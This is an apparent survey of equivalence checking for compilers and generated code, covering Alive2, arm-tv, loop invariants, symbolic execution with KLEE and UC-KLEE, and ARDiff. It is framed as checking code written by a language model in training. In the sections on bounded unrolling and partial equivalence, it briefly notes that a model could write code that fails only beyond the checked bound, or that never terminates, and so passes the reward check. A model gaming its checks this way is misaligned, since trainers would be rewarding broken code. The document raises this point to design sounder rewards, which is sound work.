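Many functions read and write memory through pointers, so the checker has to work out which object each access touches. If a function writes through p and then reads through q, the value it reads depends on whether p and q point to the same place. Without further information, the solver has to consider every object for every access, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

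In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues describe how Alive2 limits this. Each variable in memory and each allocation is a separate block. A pointer is a block number followed by an offset, the position within the block. Each block has its own array mapping offsets to bytes. Since Alive2 unrolls loops a fixed number of times, it can count in advance how many blocks a function might use and give the block number only as many bits as it needs.

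Their example is a function that allocates memory, calls an unknown function g, and writes through the pointer that g returns:

```
f(p):  q = malloc(4)
       *q = 42
       r = g(p + 1)
       *r = 37
       return *q
```

LLVM removes the allocation and returns 42 directly. This is correct only if neither g nor the write through r can change the memory at q. LLVM's rules guarantee that, because f never passes q's address to other code, and a program may not reach a block by guessing its address. The encoding builds this rule into the block numbers by using a leading 1 for memory allocated inside the function, so q gets block 100 and p gets 000. The pointer r may point to block 000 or 001, and block 011 stands for everything else that g can reach. The write through r changes only the arrays for blocks 000 and 001, so reading from q gives 42 without any search.

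Using a separate array for each memory block works well when pointers have few possible targets. In the five programs that Lee and colleagues tested, half of the pointers could refer to only one block and about 80% to at most three, while a typical function had 7 to 13 blocks. When a pointer could refer to many blocks, the formula needs a case for each, so one shared array would be more compact.

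A call to malloc can fail and return a null pointer, which some programs check for and others ignore. Assuming that malloc always succeeds would let a candidate pass after deleting these checks. Assuming that malloc can fail at any time would give a program without checks undefined behaviour in at least one execution, and any candidate would then count as a refinement of that program. Lee and colleagues therefore require a candidate to pass under both assumptions.

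### What Alive2 found and what it left undecided

The first large test of Alive2 used LLVM's test suite, which has about 36,000 functions that test IR optimizations. The run took two and a half hours on an eight-core computer and found 121 refinement failures. Fifteen came from errors in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool runs. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time the paper appeared in 2021. The tests had been passing because they compare LLVM's output with the text developers expected, which was sometimes incorrect code.

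One subtle bug came from reordering additions. The original code added four signed 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, with overflow producing poison. To save instructions, LLVM computed (a + c) + (b + d) instead. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original running total goes 100, 0, 100, 0 and never overflows. The new version starts with 100 + 100, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number, so it returns poison. The fix was to let the new additions wrap around.

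Another 43 of the failures involved undef, which can take a different value each time the program uses it. Liao and colleagues note that LLVM's developers have since deprecated undef, so such errors should become rarer.

Lopes and colleagues then compiled five ordinary programs and ran Alive2 on the functions that LLVM's passes had changed. They limited each solver call to one minute and one gigabyte of memory.

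| Program | Changed functions, before and after a pass | Proved | Refuted | Out of time or memory | Unsupported code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |
| All five | 24,400 | 5,364 | 84 | 5,934 | 12,840 |

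Alive2 settled about 22% of the changes. Another 24% exceeded the solver's limits, and 53% contained something that Alive2 could not model, most often function pointers or library routines for text and input/output. Of the changes it could model, Alive2 settled 48%. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5% and the number of refutations by less than 17%.

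The refutations were reliable. Lopes and colleagues inspected all 84 and traced most of them to a single LLVM transformation, which replaced "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". When x is false and y is poison, the first expression returns false and the second returns poison.

Acceptances were less reliable. When Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen known LLVM bugs, it caught 29 and missed seven because of simplifications in its model of how programs run. Triggering one of the seven required an infinite loop, and triggering another took about 65,000 passes through a loop. Alive2 missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even when it has their addresses. After the team rewrote the seven test cases to avoid these gaps, Alive2 caught all but one, which timed out.

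### From IR to machine code

Alive2 is now part of LLVM development. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) count more than 900 entries in LLVM's issue tracker that link to Alive2's online version. They credit the tool in their conference slides with finding hundreds of bugs, and more than 1,300 changes to LLVM mention it as evidence of their correctness.

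Berger and colleagues extended the check to machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones. Their tool, arm-tv, compiles a function to ARM instructions, translates those instructions back into IR, lets LLVM simplify the result, and uses Alive2 to compare it with the original. In one example, LLVM turned a library call that compares eight bytes of memory into two loads, two byte-order reversals and a single comparison, and arm-tv validated the change in about half a second.

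A check like this requires an exact description of what every instruction does. The team wrote one by hand for about 1,400 instructions and derived another from ARM's official machine-readable specification. Testing found many errors in the handwritten version and very few in the derived one. Of the instructions that appeared in LLVM's tests, the handwritten version lacked 641 and the derived version lacked 11.

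Pointers are harder to handle in machine code, where a pointer is a 64-bit number that can refer to any address. At first, this made Alive2 so slow that it sometimes failed on functions with only two memory operations. Berger and colleagues recovered much of the speed by copying facts from the original function, for example that a pointer lies inside a valid block. This is safe because the original function would have undefined behaviour if any of these facts were false.

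The tool could use up to ten minutes of processor time and four gigabytes of memory per function. On 232,981 functions from LLVM's tests, the improvements cut time-outs from 7.0% to 3.1%. The team had already removed functions that Alive2 did not support, which partly explains the low figure. On 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of real C and C++ programs, time-outs fell only from 43% to 40%. The tool could not model some of the remaining functions, most often because of exception handling. The SPEC functions are larger and use more pointers, and they are probably a better guide to how the method would do on a typical project's code.

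Even so, arm-tv found 46 previously unknown bugs. One was in code that replaces a single byte in a 16-byte vector at a position computed at run time. LLVM's rules make the new vector poison if the position is above 15. The ARM code added the position to the vector's address and wrote there, so a large value would overwrite unrelated memory. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code keeps only the lowest four bits of the position, so a bad position gives a useless result but never causes a write outside the vector. An ordinary test would have found the bug only if it used a bad position and someone noticed the damage elsewhere in memory.

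Briles and Regehr (2025), in *Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend*, apply the same approach to RISC-V, another family of processors. They show a function that counts the zeros at the end of a 7-bit number and returns 0 if the number is 0. The machine code LLVM generates for it clears the lowest bit of every count, so for the input 2 (10 in binary) it returns 0 instead of 1.

Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, cover more of the compiler in one step. They compare the unoptimized IR for a C function with its optimized x86 machine code, including for functions that reserve an amount of memory known only at run time. Their largest examples have over 100 lines of C and over 200 machine instructions. Many contain loops. They handle these by matching the passes through a loop in one program with the passes in the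 other, whereas Alive2 would unroll the loop and check only a fixed number of passes.

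## Loops

A solver can compare two loop-free functions because each becomes one finite formula. A loop whose number of passes depends on the input has no such formula, since every extra pass adds steps to the calculation. A checker therefore has to stop after a fixed number of passes or find an argument that covers any number of them.

### A sum and its formula

Both of these functions take and return an unsigned 32-bit integer, and all their arithmetic wraps around at 2^32:

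```
reference(n):  s = 0
               i = 0
               while i < n:
                   s = s + i
                   i = i + 1
               return s

candidate(n):  return n * (n - 1) / 2
```

The reference program adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1 in a loop. The candidate computes the same sum as n(n − 1)/2, and the two agree for every n up to 65,536. At n = 65,537 the sum is 2,147,516,416, which fits in 32 bits, so the reference program returns it. The candidate first multiplies 65,537 by 65,536. The product, 4,295,032,832, wraps to 65,536, which the candidate halves to return 32,768.

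The wrapped product is missing a bit that, after halving, should be the highest bit of the answer. The candidate is wrong whenever that bit should be 1, which happens for just under half of all inputs. Tests with small numbers never include these inputs. Tests with random 32-bit numbers would find one within a few attempts, though each attempt could take billions of passes through the loop.

One way to correct the formula is to multiply in 64-bit arithmetic, halve the product and keep the lowest 32 bits. Confirming this by running the loop from the start for every input would take centuries.

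### Unrolling up to a bound

A bounded check replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores inputs that need more. With three copies, the reference program becomes:

```
s = 0
if 0 < n: s = s + 0
if 1 < n: s = s + 1
if 2 < n: s = s + 2
return s          (only for n up to 3)
```

This code has no loop, so a solver can compare it with the candidate, and it will find no difference. The same is true for every bound up to 65,536. Liao and colleagues call the choice of bound a dilemma because a low bound misses bugs that appear only in later passes and a high one makes the formula too hard to solve. Each copy in this example only adds a constant, so a user willing to wait might reach 65,537 copies. A loop that multiplies unknown numbers or follows pointers would become too hard to solve long before that. Proving the corrected formula this way would take more than four billion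 copies.

A counterexample from a bounded check is a real difference between the programs, but an acceptance covers only executions within the bound. A model in training could learn to write code whose errors appear only beyond that bound. Bounded checking works best when the code itself limits the number of iterations. If a function always processes 16 bytes, one per iteration, 16 copies of the loop body cover every execution.

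### Invariants and induction

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) gives the three conditions that make one useful, following a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969:

- the invariant holds when the loop starts;
- if it holds and the loop continues, it still holds after one more pass;
- if it holds and the loop stops, the desired result follows.

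The first two conditions cover any number of passes by induction. All three concern code without loops, so a solver can check them.

For the sum, the candidate itself suggests an invariant: i is at most n, and s equals candidate(i). The first condition holds because candidate(0) is 0. The third holds because the loop stops when i reaches n, which leaves s equal to candidate(n). The second gives this query:

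find i, n such that i < n and candidate(i) + i ≠ candidate(i + 1)

The values i = 65,536 and n = 65,537 satisfy it. On the left, 2,147,450,880 + 65,536 is 2,147,516,416, while the right side is 32,768. The solver might return a different i, but whichever it returns, the two programs must differ at i or at i + 1, so running both programs on those two inputs confirms the bug. For the corrected formula, the second condition follows from one line of algebra:

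i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2

That proves the two programs equivalent on all 2^32 inputs. (An SMT solver may still struggle with the multiplications, which a proof assistant can handle by algebra.)

This guess works because stopping the loop early gives the correct answer for a smaller input. Many loops don't have that property, so their invariants must be found another way. A weak invariant is easy to find but of little use. For example, "i is at most n" meets the first two conditions but gives no information about s. Liao and colleagues have a language model write the invariant when loop-free code replaces a single loop, and they use Lean to check the resulting proof.

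### Running two loops side by side

When the candidate also has a loop, a proof often doesn't need to describe what either loop computes. This version of the sum adds two numbers in each pass:

```
paired(n):  s = 0
            i = 0
            if n is odd: i = 1
            while i < n:
                s = s + 2*i + 1
                i = i + 2
            return s
```

If n is odd, the function skips 0, which adds nothing, so an even count of numbers remains. Each pass then adds i and i + 1 together.

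Running the reference program to the end, then running this one and comparing the results would require a full description of both sums. It is easier to match one pass of the new loop with two passes of the old one. Writing s' and i' for the new program's variables, the following relation holds at every match:

s = s', i = i', i ≤ n, and n − i is even

If i is less than n, then n − i is at least 2, so the reference program makes two more passes and adds i and i + 1. The new program adds 2i + 1, which is the same amount, so the relation holds again. This proof does not use the formula n(n − 1)/2.

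A simulation relation is a list of matched points in two programs, with a statement connecting their variables at each point. A product program is a single program that runs the matched pieces in turn, so that a question about two programs becomes a question about one. Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, list what a solver has to establish:

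- each matched pair of pieces preserves the relation;
- no execution leaves the matched pieces;
- neither program can stand still forever while the other keeps running;
- the relation at the end implies equal results and equal memory.

How the checker matches the passes of two loops can decide whether the proof succeeds. *Relational Verification using Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives two functions that find the largest element of an array. One takes the first element as its starting maximum and loops over the rest. The other loops over every element and treats the first as a special case. If the checker matches first pass with first pass, the two loops stay one position apart, and the proof needs an invariant about every element seen so far. If the checker runs the second function's first pass separately, the loops line up, and the proof only needs the invariant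 that both loops have the same position and the same maximum.

### Matching function calls

Regression verification applies a similar idea to functions that call themselves, and any loop can be rewritten in that form:

sum(n) = 0 if n = 0, otherwise sum(n − 1) + (n − 1)

Suppose a candidate adds the same two terms in the opposite order. The checker replaces the inner call in both versions with the same unknown function U, assuming only that U gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The solver looks for a case where U(n − 1) + (n − 1) differs from (n − 1) + U(n − 1). There is none, whatever U is, so the functions agree by induction. The assumption about U serves as the invariant, so nobody has to write one. Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that this automatic invariant is enough in most practical cases when comparing successive versions of a program.

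The method also breaks up large programs. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes a tool that starts with the functions at the bottom of the call graph and works upwards. Once the tool has proved a pair of functions equivalent, it can replace both with the same unknown function while checking their callers (Strichman, *Regression Verification*, talk).

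Rewritten this way, the candidate that adds two numbers at a time calls itself on n − 2, while the reference program calls itself on n − 1. U(n − 1) and U(n − 2) could be any two numbers, so the proof fails. Strichman and Veitsman (2016), in *Regression verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, found that no existing equivalence checker could handle mismatched recursions like this. They expand one function more often than the other and treat the smallest inputs separately. Expanding the reference program once more gives U(n − 2) + (n − 2) + (n − 1), which equals the candidate's U(n − 2) + 2n − 3.

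The original candidate, n(n − 1)/2, contains no call to replace with U, so the solver can set U(0) to 5 and report a difference at n = 1 that doesn't exist. The result is therefore undecided.

Sayedoff and Strichman note that researchers in this field usually prove partial equivalence, which requires equal outputs only when both functions finish. A candidate that never finishes is therefore partially equivalent to every program, so a reward based on this standard would need separate evidence that the candidate finishes. Churchill and colleagues use stricter conditions, which guarantee that if one program finishes without an error, the other does too.

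### Guessing the relation from test runs

To match two loops, a checker has to know which passes belong together. It can often work this out by running both programs. With n = 5, the sum and its two-at-a-time version have these values each time they reach the loop test:

| Reference program: i | Reference program: s | Two at a time: i' | Two at a time: s' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
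| 2 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | | |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Pairing the states in which i = i' suggests that two passes of the old loop correspond to one pass of the new loop, and that s = s' at each match. These are guesses from test runs, so a solver must then prove them for all inputs. If every test run used an odd n, the data would also suggest that i is always odd at a match. The solver would find that an even n breaks this rule, and the checker would drop it.

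*Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013) had already used run data in this way, but it matched loop passes one to one, which fails once a compiler has unrolled a loop. Churchill and colleagues remove that restriction. Their checker takes two functions in x86 machine code and a set of test inputs. It guesses an equation relating a counter or pointer in one function to one in the other, uses some of the runs to build a match, and rejects the match if other runs don't fit it. It tried a median of 1,130 equations per problem. About 3% of them led to a usable match, and every problem had at least eight.

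They tested the checker on 28 loops from a benchmark for vectorizing compilers, which rewrite loops so that one instruction handles several array elements. For each loop, they compared lightly optimized code from the compiler GCC with heavily optimized code from GCC and from another compiler, Clang, for a total of 56 pairs. The checker proved 55 pairs equivalent and ran out of time on the other. This rate applies to a fairly narrow class of loops, because the team replaced floating-point numbers with integers, assumed that arrays do not overlap, and left out loops with function calls or two-dimensional arrays.

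The proofs took a median of 45 hours of processor time, and the slowest took 1,166. The typical cost was only $0.45 because the team rented very cheap machines, but training requires many checks. At 45 hours each, checking the 512 candidates in one step of DeepSeek-R1's first training run would take about 23,000 processor hours.

Some useful proofs are much faster. The GNU C Library contains a hand-optimized version of strlen, which finds the length of a piece of text. This version reads eight characters at a time once it reaches a suitable memory address. The library's test compares it with a simple version on a set of inputs. Churchill and colleagues' checker proved the two equivalent on all inputs in 3.3 minutes on one processor core. The fast version can read a few bytes past the end of the text, which is harmless on x86 processors because they grant access to memory in whole pages. However,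 the checker does not model page faults, so it could miss a harmful read in another program.

### Compiled C programs

Dynamo, the tool that Rose and Bansal built to compare C functions with optimized machine code, finds the match without test inputs. It builds the product program one piece at a time. For each path through the machine code, it picks a C path, which may go around a loop several times, and looks for relations that hold at the end of both. When the solver refutes a guess, Dynamo uses the counterexample to discard other matches that would fail for the same reason. The user limits how many passes through a C loop can match one pass through a machine-code loop, but the finished proof covers any number of passes.

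| Code | Optimization | Functions proved |
|---|---|---|
| 18 small C functions, three compilers | High | 45 of 54 |
| bzip2, a compression program | Reduced | 64 of 72 |
| bzip2 | Level 1 | 60 of 72 |
| bzip2 | Level 2 | 54 of 72 |

In the first test, six of the nine failures occurred because Dynamo did not find the necessary relation. It searches mainly for equations and inequalities in which each variable is multiplied only by a constant. A relation such as s = i(i − 1)/2 multiplies i by itself, so it lies outside that search.

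On bzip2 at the reduced level, the 64 proofs took about four hours of processor time. One function with 70 lines of C and 14 loops needed 5,611 solver queries. The other eight functions, all with more than 190 machine instructions, timed out. When Rose and Bansal split the large functions into smaller ones, Dynamo validated the whole program, partly because the split prevented some optimizations. A model that kept its functions short would probably make its changes easier to check.

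Alive2 settled only about 16% of its bzip2 changes, but it checked each compiler pass separately and had much less time than Dynamo's default of eight hours per function.

The checker by Churchill and colleagues returns only "equivalent" or "unknown", so a trainer would still need tests or a bounded check to reject wrong candidates.

### Learning which proof to try

A checker has many ways to match two programs, and trying them all takes too long. Chen and colleagues built a tool, Coeus, that uses a neural network to choose among 37 proof rules, such as running two loops in step or separating a loop's first pass from the rest. The network ranks the rules at each stage, and the tool goes back and tries another if a choice fails. During training, the network received a reward when its choices led to a complete proof.

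A solver has to prove the conditions that each rule produces, so a bad choice by the network wastes time but can't cause a false acceptance. In a learned reward, the model's mistakes directly affect the score.

Chen and colleagues tested Coeus on 153 changes made by the ROSE compiler and on 106 pairs of human-written programs, many of them different solutions to the same programming puzzle. With five minutes per problem, Coeus solved 229 of the 259. Two earlier tools, Descartes and VeriMap, solved 121 and 52, partly because they did not support some of the language features involved. On the 52 human-written problems that all three tools supported, Coeus solved 92%, Descartes 71% and VeriMap 44%.

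Training accounts for much of the result. On the ROSE problems, the same tool solved 89% with the trained network and less than 58% without it. A network trained on one set of problems did much worse on the other, so a new kind of code would probably need new training. The human-written pairs are closest to what a language model produces, although some of those problems involved proving a different property, such as that two programs are not equivalent.

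### Reordered loops and different algorithms

The difficulty of a proof depends on how much the two programs have in common while they run:

| Change to the loop | What the proof has to relate | Methods that can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Same passes, rewritten body | Variables after each pass | Regression verification, product programs |
| Unrolling, or separating the first pass | One pass and several passes | Product programs, uneven expansion of recursive functions |
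| Vectorizing | Groups of passes, leftover elements and memory | Churchill and colleagues, Dynamo |
| Swapping nested loops or merging two loops | Memory that matches only at the end | Checkers for affine programs |
| A formula or a different algorithm | The complete result of each program | A separate invariant for each loop |

Dynamo also can't prove that turning repeated code back into a loop is correct, although it can prove that unrolling a loop is.

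Reordering loop iterations makes equivalence harder to prove because it changes the order of writes to memory. If one program fills a grid row by row and the other column by column, their memories can differ in any number of places halfway through. The relations that Churchill and colleagues use can list only a fixed number of differences. For affine programs, in which loop limits and array positions are simple sums of the loop counters, Churchill and colleagues point to other methods that can typically track where each iteration moves.

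Two programs can compute the same total with loops that are too different to match. In another example from Churchill and colleagues, one function adds 1 to a total m times inside a loop that runs n times, while the other adds m to the total n times. One pass of the second function's loop corresponds to m passes of the first function's inner loop, and m can be any number, so no match of fixed length exists. They could prove the pair equivalent only after restricting m to a few values.

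Programs that use different algorithms may have no matching states until they finish. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, rearrange a list in different ways and agree only on the sorted result. To prove them equivalent, a checker would have to show that each returns the input's elements in sorted order. That is a specification, and a main reason for using a reference program was to avoid needing one. *Relational Program Reasoning Using Compiler IR* (Kiefer, Klebanov and Ulbrich, 2016) notes that relations become harder for solvers to find automatically as the programs' structures diverge, and that these solvers are mostly limited to linear arithmetic.

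Much of the 2026 work on finding invariants concerns single programs. Proofs about different algorithms need such invariants, which can also help with matched loops, since a product program is itself a single program. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) looks for invariants in run data without a fixed list of shapes, while *A Fresh Look at Best Inductive Loop Invariant Synthesis for Bit-Vector Relations* (2026) handles fixed-width integers like those in the sum. *InvWeaver* (2026) handles programs whose loops affect each other, and *Not All Invariants Are Equal* trains small language models to write invariants. For the sum, any of these tools would have to find s = i(i − 1)/2, with the right treatment of overflow. Checking the corrected formula would then take only loop-free queries.

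## Symbolic execution, and code that reads, writes and calls other systems

Alive2 merges the two sides of a branch into one if-then-else expression, whereas symbolic execution follows every path through the code separately. It runs the program on unknown inputs and records, for each path, the condition an input must meet to take that path and the result the path returns. Because this resembles an ordinary run, the method extends to whole programs, including ones that open files and print text.

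### Two branches, three paths

The slides *Improving Software Reliability* introduce the method with a faulty function for the absolute value of a number. Here it is the candidate, next to a correct reference program:

```
reference(x):  if x > 0: return x
               return -x

candidate(x):  if x < 0: return -x
               if x == 1234: return -x
               return x
```

Suppose x is a signed 32-bit integer. Symbolic execution of the candidate starts with no restriction on x. At the test x < 0, the tool asks an SMT solver which outcomes are possible. Both are, so the tool copies the program's state, adds x < 0 to one copy's path condition and x ≥ 0 to the other's, and continues with both. The copy with x ≥ 0 splits again at the comparison with 1234, which gives three paths:

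| Path condition | Result |
|---|---|
| x < 0 | −x |
| x ≥ 0 and x = 1234 | −x |
| x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 1234 | x |

The reference program has two paths. To compare the versions, the checker takes each pair of paths and asks whether any input satisfies both conditions and gives different results:

| Reference program | Candidate: x < 0, returns −x | Candidate: x = 1234, returns −x | Candidate: other x ≥ 0, returns x |
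|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0, returns x | Impossible | Differ: 1234 and −1234 | Equal |
| x ≤ 0, returns −x | Equal | Impossible | Equal, since x must be 0 |

A random test has about a one in four billion chance of trying 1234, but the solver gets it directly from the path condition. Without the faulty line, every possible pair of paths would agree, which would prove the two functions equivalent.

The number of paths through a program limits symbolic execution. Each independent branch doubles that number, so 10 branches make 1,024 paths and 30 make about 1.07 billion, which would take about 12 days to explore at a thousand paths a second. A loop whose length depends on the input adds a branch on every pass, so there may be no longest path and the exploration may never finish.

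### Cross-checking Unix tools

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler present a symbolic execution tool for C programs compiled to LLVM's intermediate representation. They ran it on GNU Coreutils, 89 small Unix programs including ls and sort. Over half have between 3,000 and 4,000 executable lines, counting library code. With one gigabyte of memory, KLEE held a peak of 51,385 unfinished states, averaged across the programs.

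Before optimization, solver queries took 92% of KLEE's running time. Leaving irrelevant conditions out of each query and reusing earlier answers reduced the average number of queries from 13,717 to 699 and shortened a five-minute run to 20 seconds. These changes make each path faster to check but don't reduce the number of paths.

To compare two functions, a programmer gives both the same unknown input and adds one line asserting that their results are equal. Whenever a path reaches that line, the solver looks for an input that follows the path and breaks the assertion. If no such input exists, the functions agree on every input that takes the path. Cadar and colleagues compare a function that computes the remainder of x divided by y with a faster version that uses a bit operation when y is a power of two. Only two paths reach the assertion, and KLEE proved the functions equivalent for every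 y except zero.

They then compared 67 Coreutils programs with their counterparts in Busybox, a collection for small devices. They linked each pair into one program, ran both halves on the same unknown arguments and files, and compared the printed text. Busybox's version of comm, which lists the differences between two files, showed no difference between a file containing "a" and one containing "b". Its version of tee, which copies its input to files, ran forever when given an empty file name. Most of the other mismatches they list were features missing from one collection. KLEE generated an input for each mismatch, so a developer could reproduce it on the original programs. Cadar and colleagues do not say for how many pairs KLEE explored every path, so the experiment shows that the method finds differences in real programs but not how often it can rule them out.

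### Starting inside a function

A change usually affects a few functions, and running the whole program to reach them wastes most of the effort. In *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* (2011), Ramos and Engler describe UC-KLEE, a version of KLEE that starts at the function. This is difficult because a function's arguments may point to memory that other code would normally have set up.

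UC-KLEE creates this memory when the function uses it. Suppose a function adds up a linked list whose items each hold a number and a pointer to the next item. The tool begins with an unknown pointer. On one path the pointer is null, so the list is empty and the function returns 0. On another path the function follows the pointer, so UC-KLEE creates an item with an unknown number and another unknown pointer. That pointer may also be null, or it may lead to another new item, up to a limit the user sets. Each new item is separate from all existing ones, so the tool never tests a list that loops back on itself or two arguments that share memory.

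After running one version, UC-KLEE restores the original memory, keeps the path condition, and runs the other version. It then compares the return values and everything reachable from them or from the arguments. Addresses may differ, but their contents must match. If both versions crash with the same kind of error, UC-KLEE counts that as a match. This avoids many false alarms on inputs that no caller would use, such as a null pointer where both versions need a valid one.

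Ramos and Engler tested UC-KLEE on two C standard libraries, Newlib and uClibc, with up to ten minutes per function:

| Comparison | Functions | Agreed on all paths | Differed | Out of time | Hit a tool limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlib and uClibc | 143 | 66 | 57 | 15 | 5 |
| Two releases of uClibc | 203 | 84 | 20 | 30 | 69 |
| uClibc with and without optimization | 622 | 335 | 70 | 85 | 132 |
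| uClibc and an identical copy | 622 | 335 | 12 | 91 | 184 |

Agreement on all paths shows that two programs are equivalent only for inputs up to a fixed size, typically 8 bytes for an array. Within that bound, symbolic execution can prove different algorithms equivalent without an invariant. For example, two libraries have different algorithms for finding the lowest 1 in a 32-bit number. One tests each bit in a loop, and the other repeatedly halves the range of possible positions. UC-KLEE explored all 33 paths through both functions in 6.8 seconds. This proves them equivalent for every input, because their only input is a 32-bit number.

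At least seven of the 57 differences between the libraries were real bugs. Others arose because the C standard allows more than one correct result. For example, isdigit must return 0 for a character that isn't a digit, but may return any nonzero number for one that is. A five-line filter that turned every nonzero result into 1 removed the false alarms for isdigit and 11 similar functions.

Comparing a function with an identical copy tests the checker, because every function is equivalent to itself. UC-KLEE confirmed equivalence for only 54% of the functions, and the 12 differences it reported were false alarms. It is unlikely to confirm correct rewrites of such functions much more often.

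In *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, Ramos and Engler (2015) applied UC-KLEE to 811 patched functions from BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, and the encryption library OpenSSL. They checked only whether each patch introduced a new crash, because a third party can't easily judge whether other differences are intentional. Given an hour per patch, UC-KLEE explored every path for 115 of them (14%). They found 12 bugs, including two that an attacker could use to crash OpenSSL.

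Starting inside a function also causes false alarms, because the tool has no information about what callers guarantee. For example, one BIND structure holds a buffer and its length. UC-KLEE treated these two fields as unrelated and reported reads past the end of buffers shorter than their stated length. A one-line rule connecting the two fields removed 623 reports. Across both projects, the tool produced 3,869 reports of crashes that occurred only in the patched version. Ramos and Engler wrote about 460 lines of such rules and kept only errors that contradicted the function's own checks, which left 60 reports, eight of them real.

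### Hiding the code that both versions share

Two versions of a function usually have most of their code in common, and exploring that code twice is often unnecessary. UC-KLEE skips paths that cannot reach a change. Differential symbolic execution, a method from 2008, goes further and replaces each shared block with an unknown function of the variables that the block uses. Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues (2020), in *ARDiff*, show what this gains and loses on a numerical function. In simplified form, the change is:

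```
acc = 200
bess = (result of a long loop)
old version:  return res / (200 + bess)
new version:  return res / (acc + bess)
```

Hiding the loop clearly helps, because both versions receive the same unknown value for bess and the checker needs neither a bound on the loop nor an invariant. But hiding the line acc = 200 causes a false alarm, because the solver may then set acc to 5 and report a difference that never occurs. As in regression verification, a proof obtained this way is still valid, because it holds whatever the hidden code returns.

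ARDiff starts with all the shared code hidden. If the solver reports a difference or returns no answer, the tool reveals one statement and tries again. It looks for a statement whose value alone could determine whether the two versions are equivalent, or one that the versions use a different number of times. Among these, it gives priority to statements outside loops and without multiplication or powers. In the example, it reveals acc = 200 and one other short line, then completes the proof with the loop still hidden.

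Badihi and colleagues compared ARDiff with their own implementation of differential symbolic execution, allowing five minutes for each pair of functions. ARDiff proved 63 of 73 equivalent pairs (86%), while the older method proved 35. Only three of ARDiff's 63 proofs relied on a loop bound. ARDiff also refuted 38 of 69 non-equivalent pairs (55%), while the older method refuted 27. Most of the functions come from scientific computing, and the team inserted the changes itself. They left out 14 methods that handle text or arrays and assumed that the rest have no side effects. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate for business software, where text handling and side effects are common.

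Shadow symbolic execution is better suited to finding a difference between two versions of a program than to proving there is none. Badihi and colleagues describe it as combining ordinary and symbolic runs to find inputs that send the two versions down different paths. For instance, if a patch changes x > 10 to x ≥ 10, the versions take different paths on the input 10. Running both on that input shows whether their results differ too.

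### Counting the inputs that a patch affects

A security patch has to change some results, so a verdict of "not equivalent" gives little information about it. *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (Sarker, Satter and Bultan, 2026) measures how much changes. Its tool uses symbolic execution to summarize the old and new code, then divides the range of each numerical input in half. If the solver shows that the two versions agree on every input in a half, or on none, the tool stops dividing that half. Otherwise it divides the half again, up to a fixed depth. The ranges with complete agreement give a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs whose results the patch doesn't change.

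One Linux patch rejects requests for more than 536,870,911 rectangles, because the size of the memory they need would not fit in a 32-bit number. It changes the result for 87.5% of all 32-bit inputs. Another Linux patch affects only the 56 values from 8 to 63. A patch to the video software FFmpeg adds a test for counts of zero or less but changes the result only for zero. The old code already rejected negative counts, because comparing them with an unsigned number converted them to huge positive ones.

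Of 90 patches to Linux, FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, about 36% changed the result for more than 90% of inputs, and 20% changed it for less than 10%. Sarker and colleagues suggest that patches affecting a large share of inputs need more testing. But this share gives every input value equal weight, even though some values occur more often in practice. Hardly any legitimate program asks for half a billion rectangles, for example, while a count of zero could occur every day. The range of affected inputs is therefore probably more useful to a reviewer than the percentage.

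Sarker and colleagues also compared good and bad patches for 50 programs, 39 of which they derived from the same collection of 90 patches. The good patches changed the program's behavior on an average of 29% of inputs, and the bad ones on 97%. Many of the bad patches came from a language model that the team had asked for overly restrictive fixes, such as returning a fixed value, so a large gap was almost certain. The code pairs were also short, from 8 to 64 lines, and the method assumes that programs always finish and give the same output for the same input.

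### Outside calls as unknown functions

That last assumption fails once a program reads a file, checks the time or contacts a server. A checker can treat such a call as an unknown function, which requires no information about what the call does. If both programs make the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, the checker gives them the same unknown answer to each call.

This rule rejects some correct changes. Suppose the reference program saves an invoice and then adds a line to a log, and the candidate does them in the opposite order. If both writes succeed, the files end up identical, but the check fails. It also fails if the candidate combines two small writes into one larger write with the same contents. Whether the order matters depends on facts outside the code, such as whether the machine might lose power between the two writes. If it does, the reference program leaves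 an unlogged invoice, and the candidate leaves a log entry for an invoice that doesn't exist.

Ignoring the order can be worse. Badihi and colleagues model a method call as a function that always returns the same value for the same arguments. This is reasonable for a square root but wrong for a random number:

```
reference():  return roll_die() + roll_die()
candidate():  return 2 * roll_die()
```

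If every call to roll_die returns the same unknown value, the solver finds the two programs equivalent, although only the reference program can return 7.

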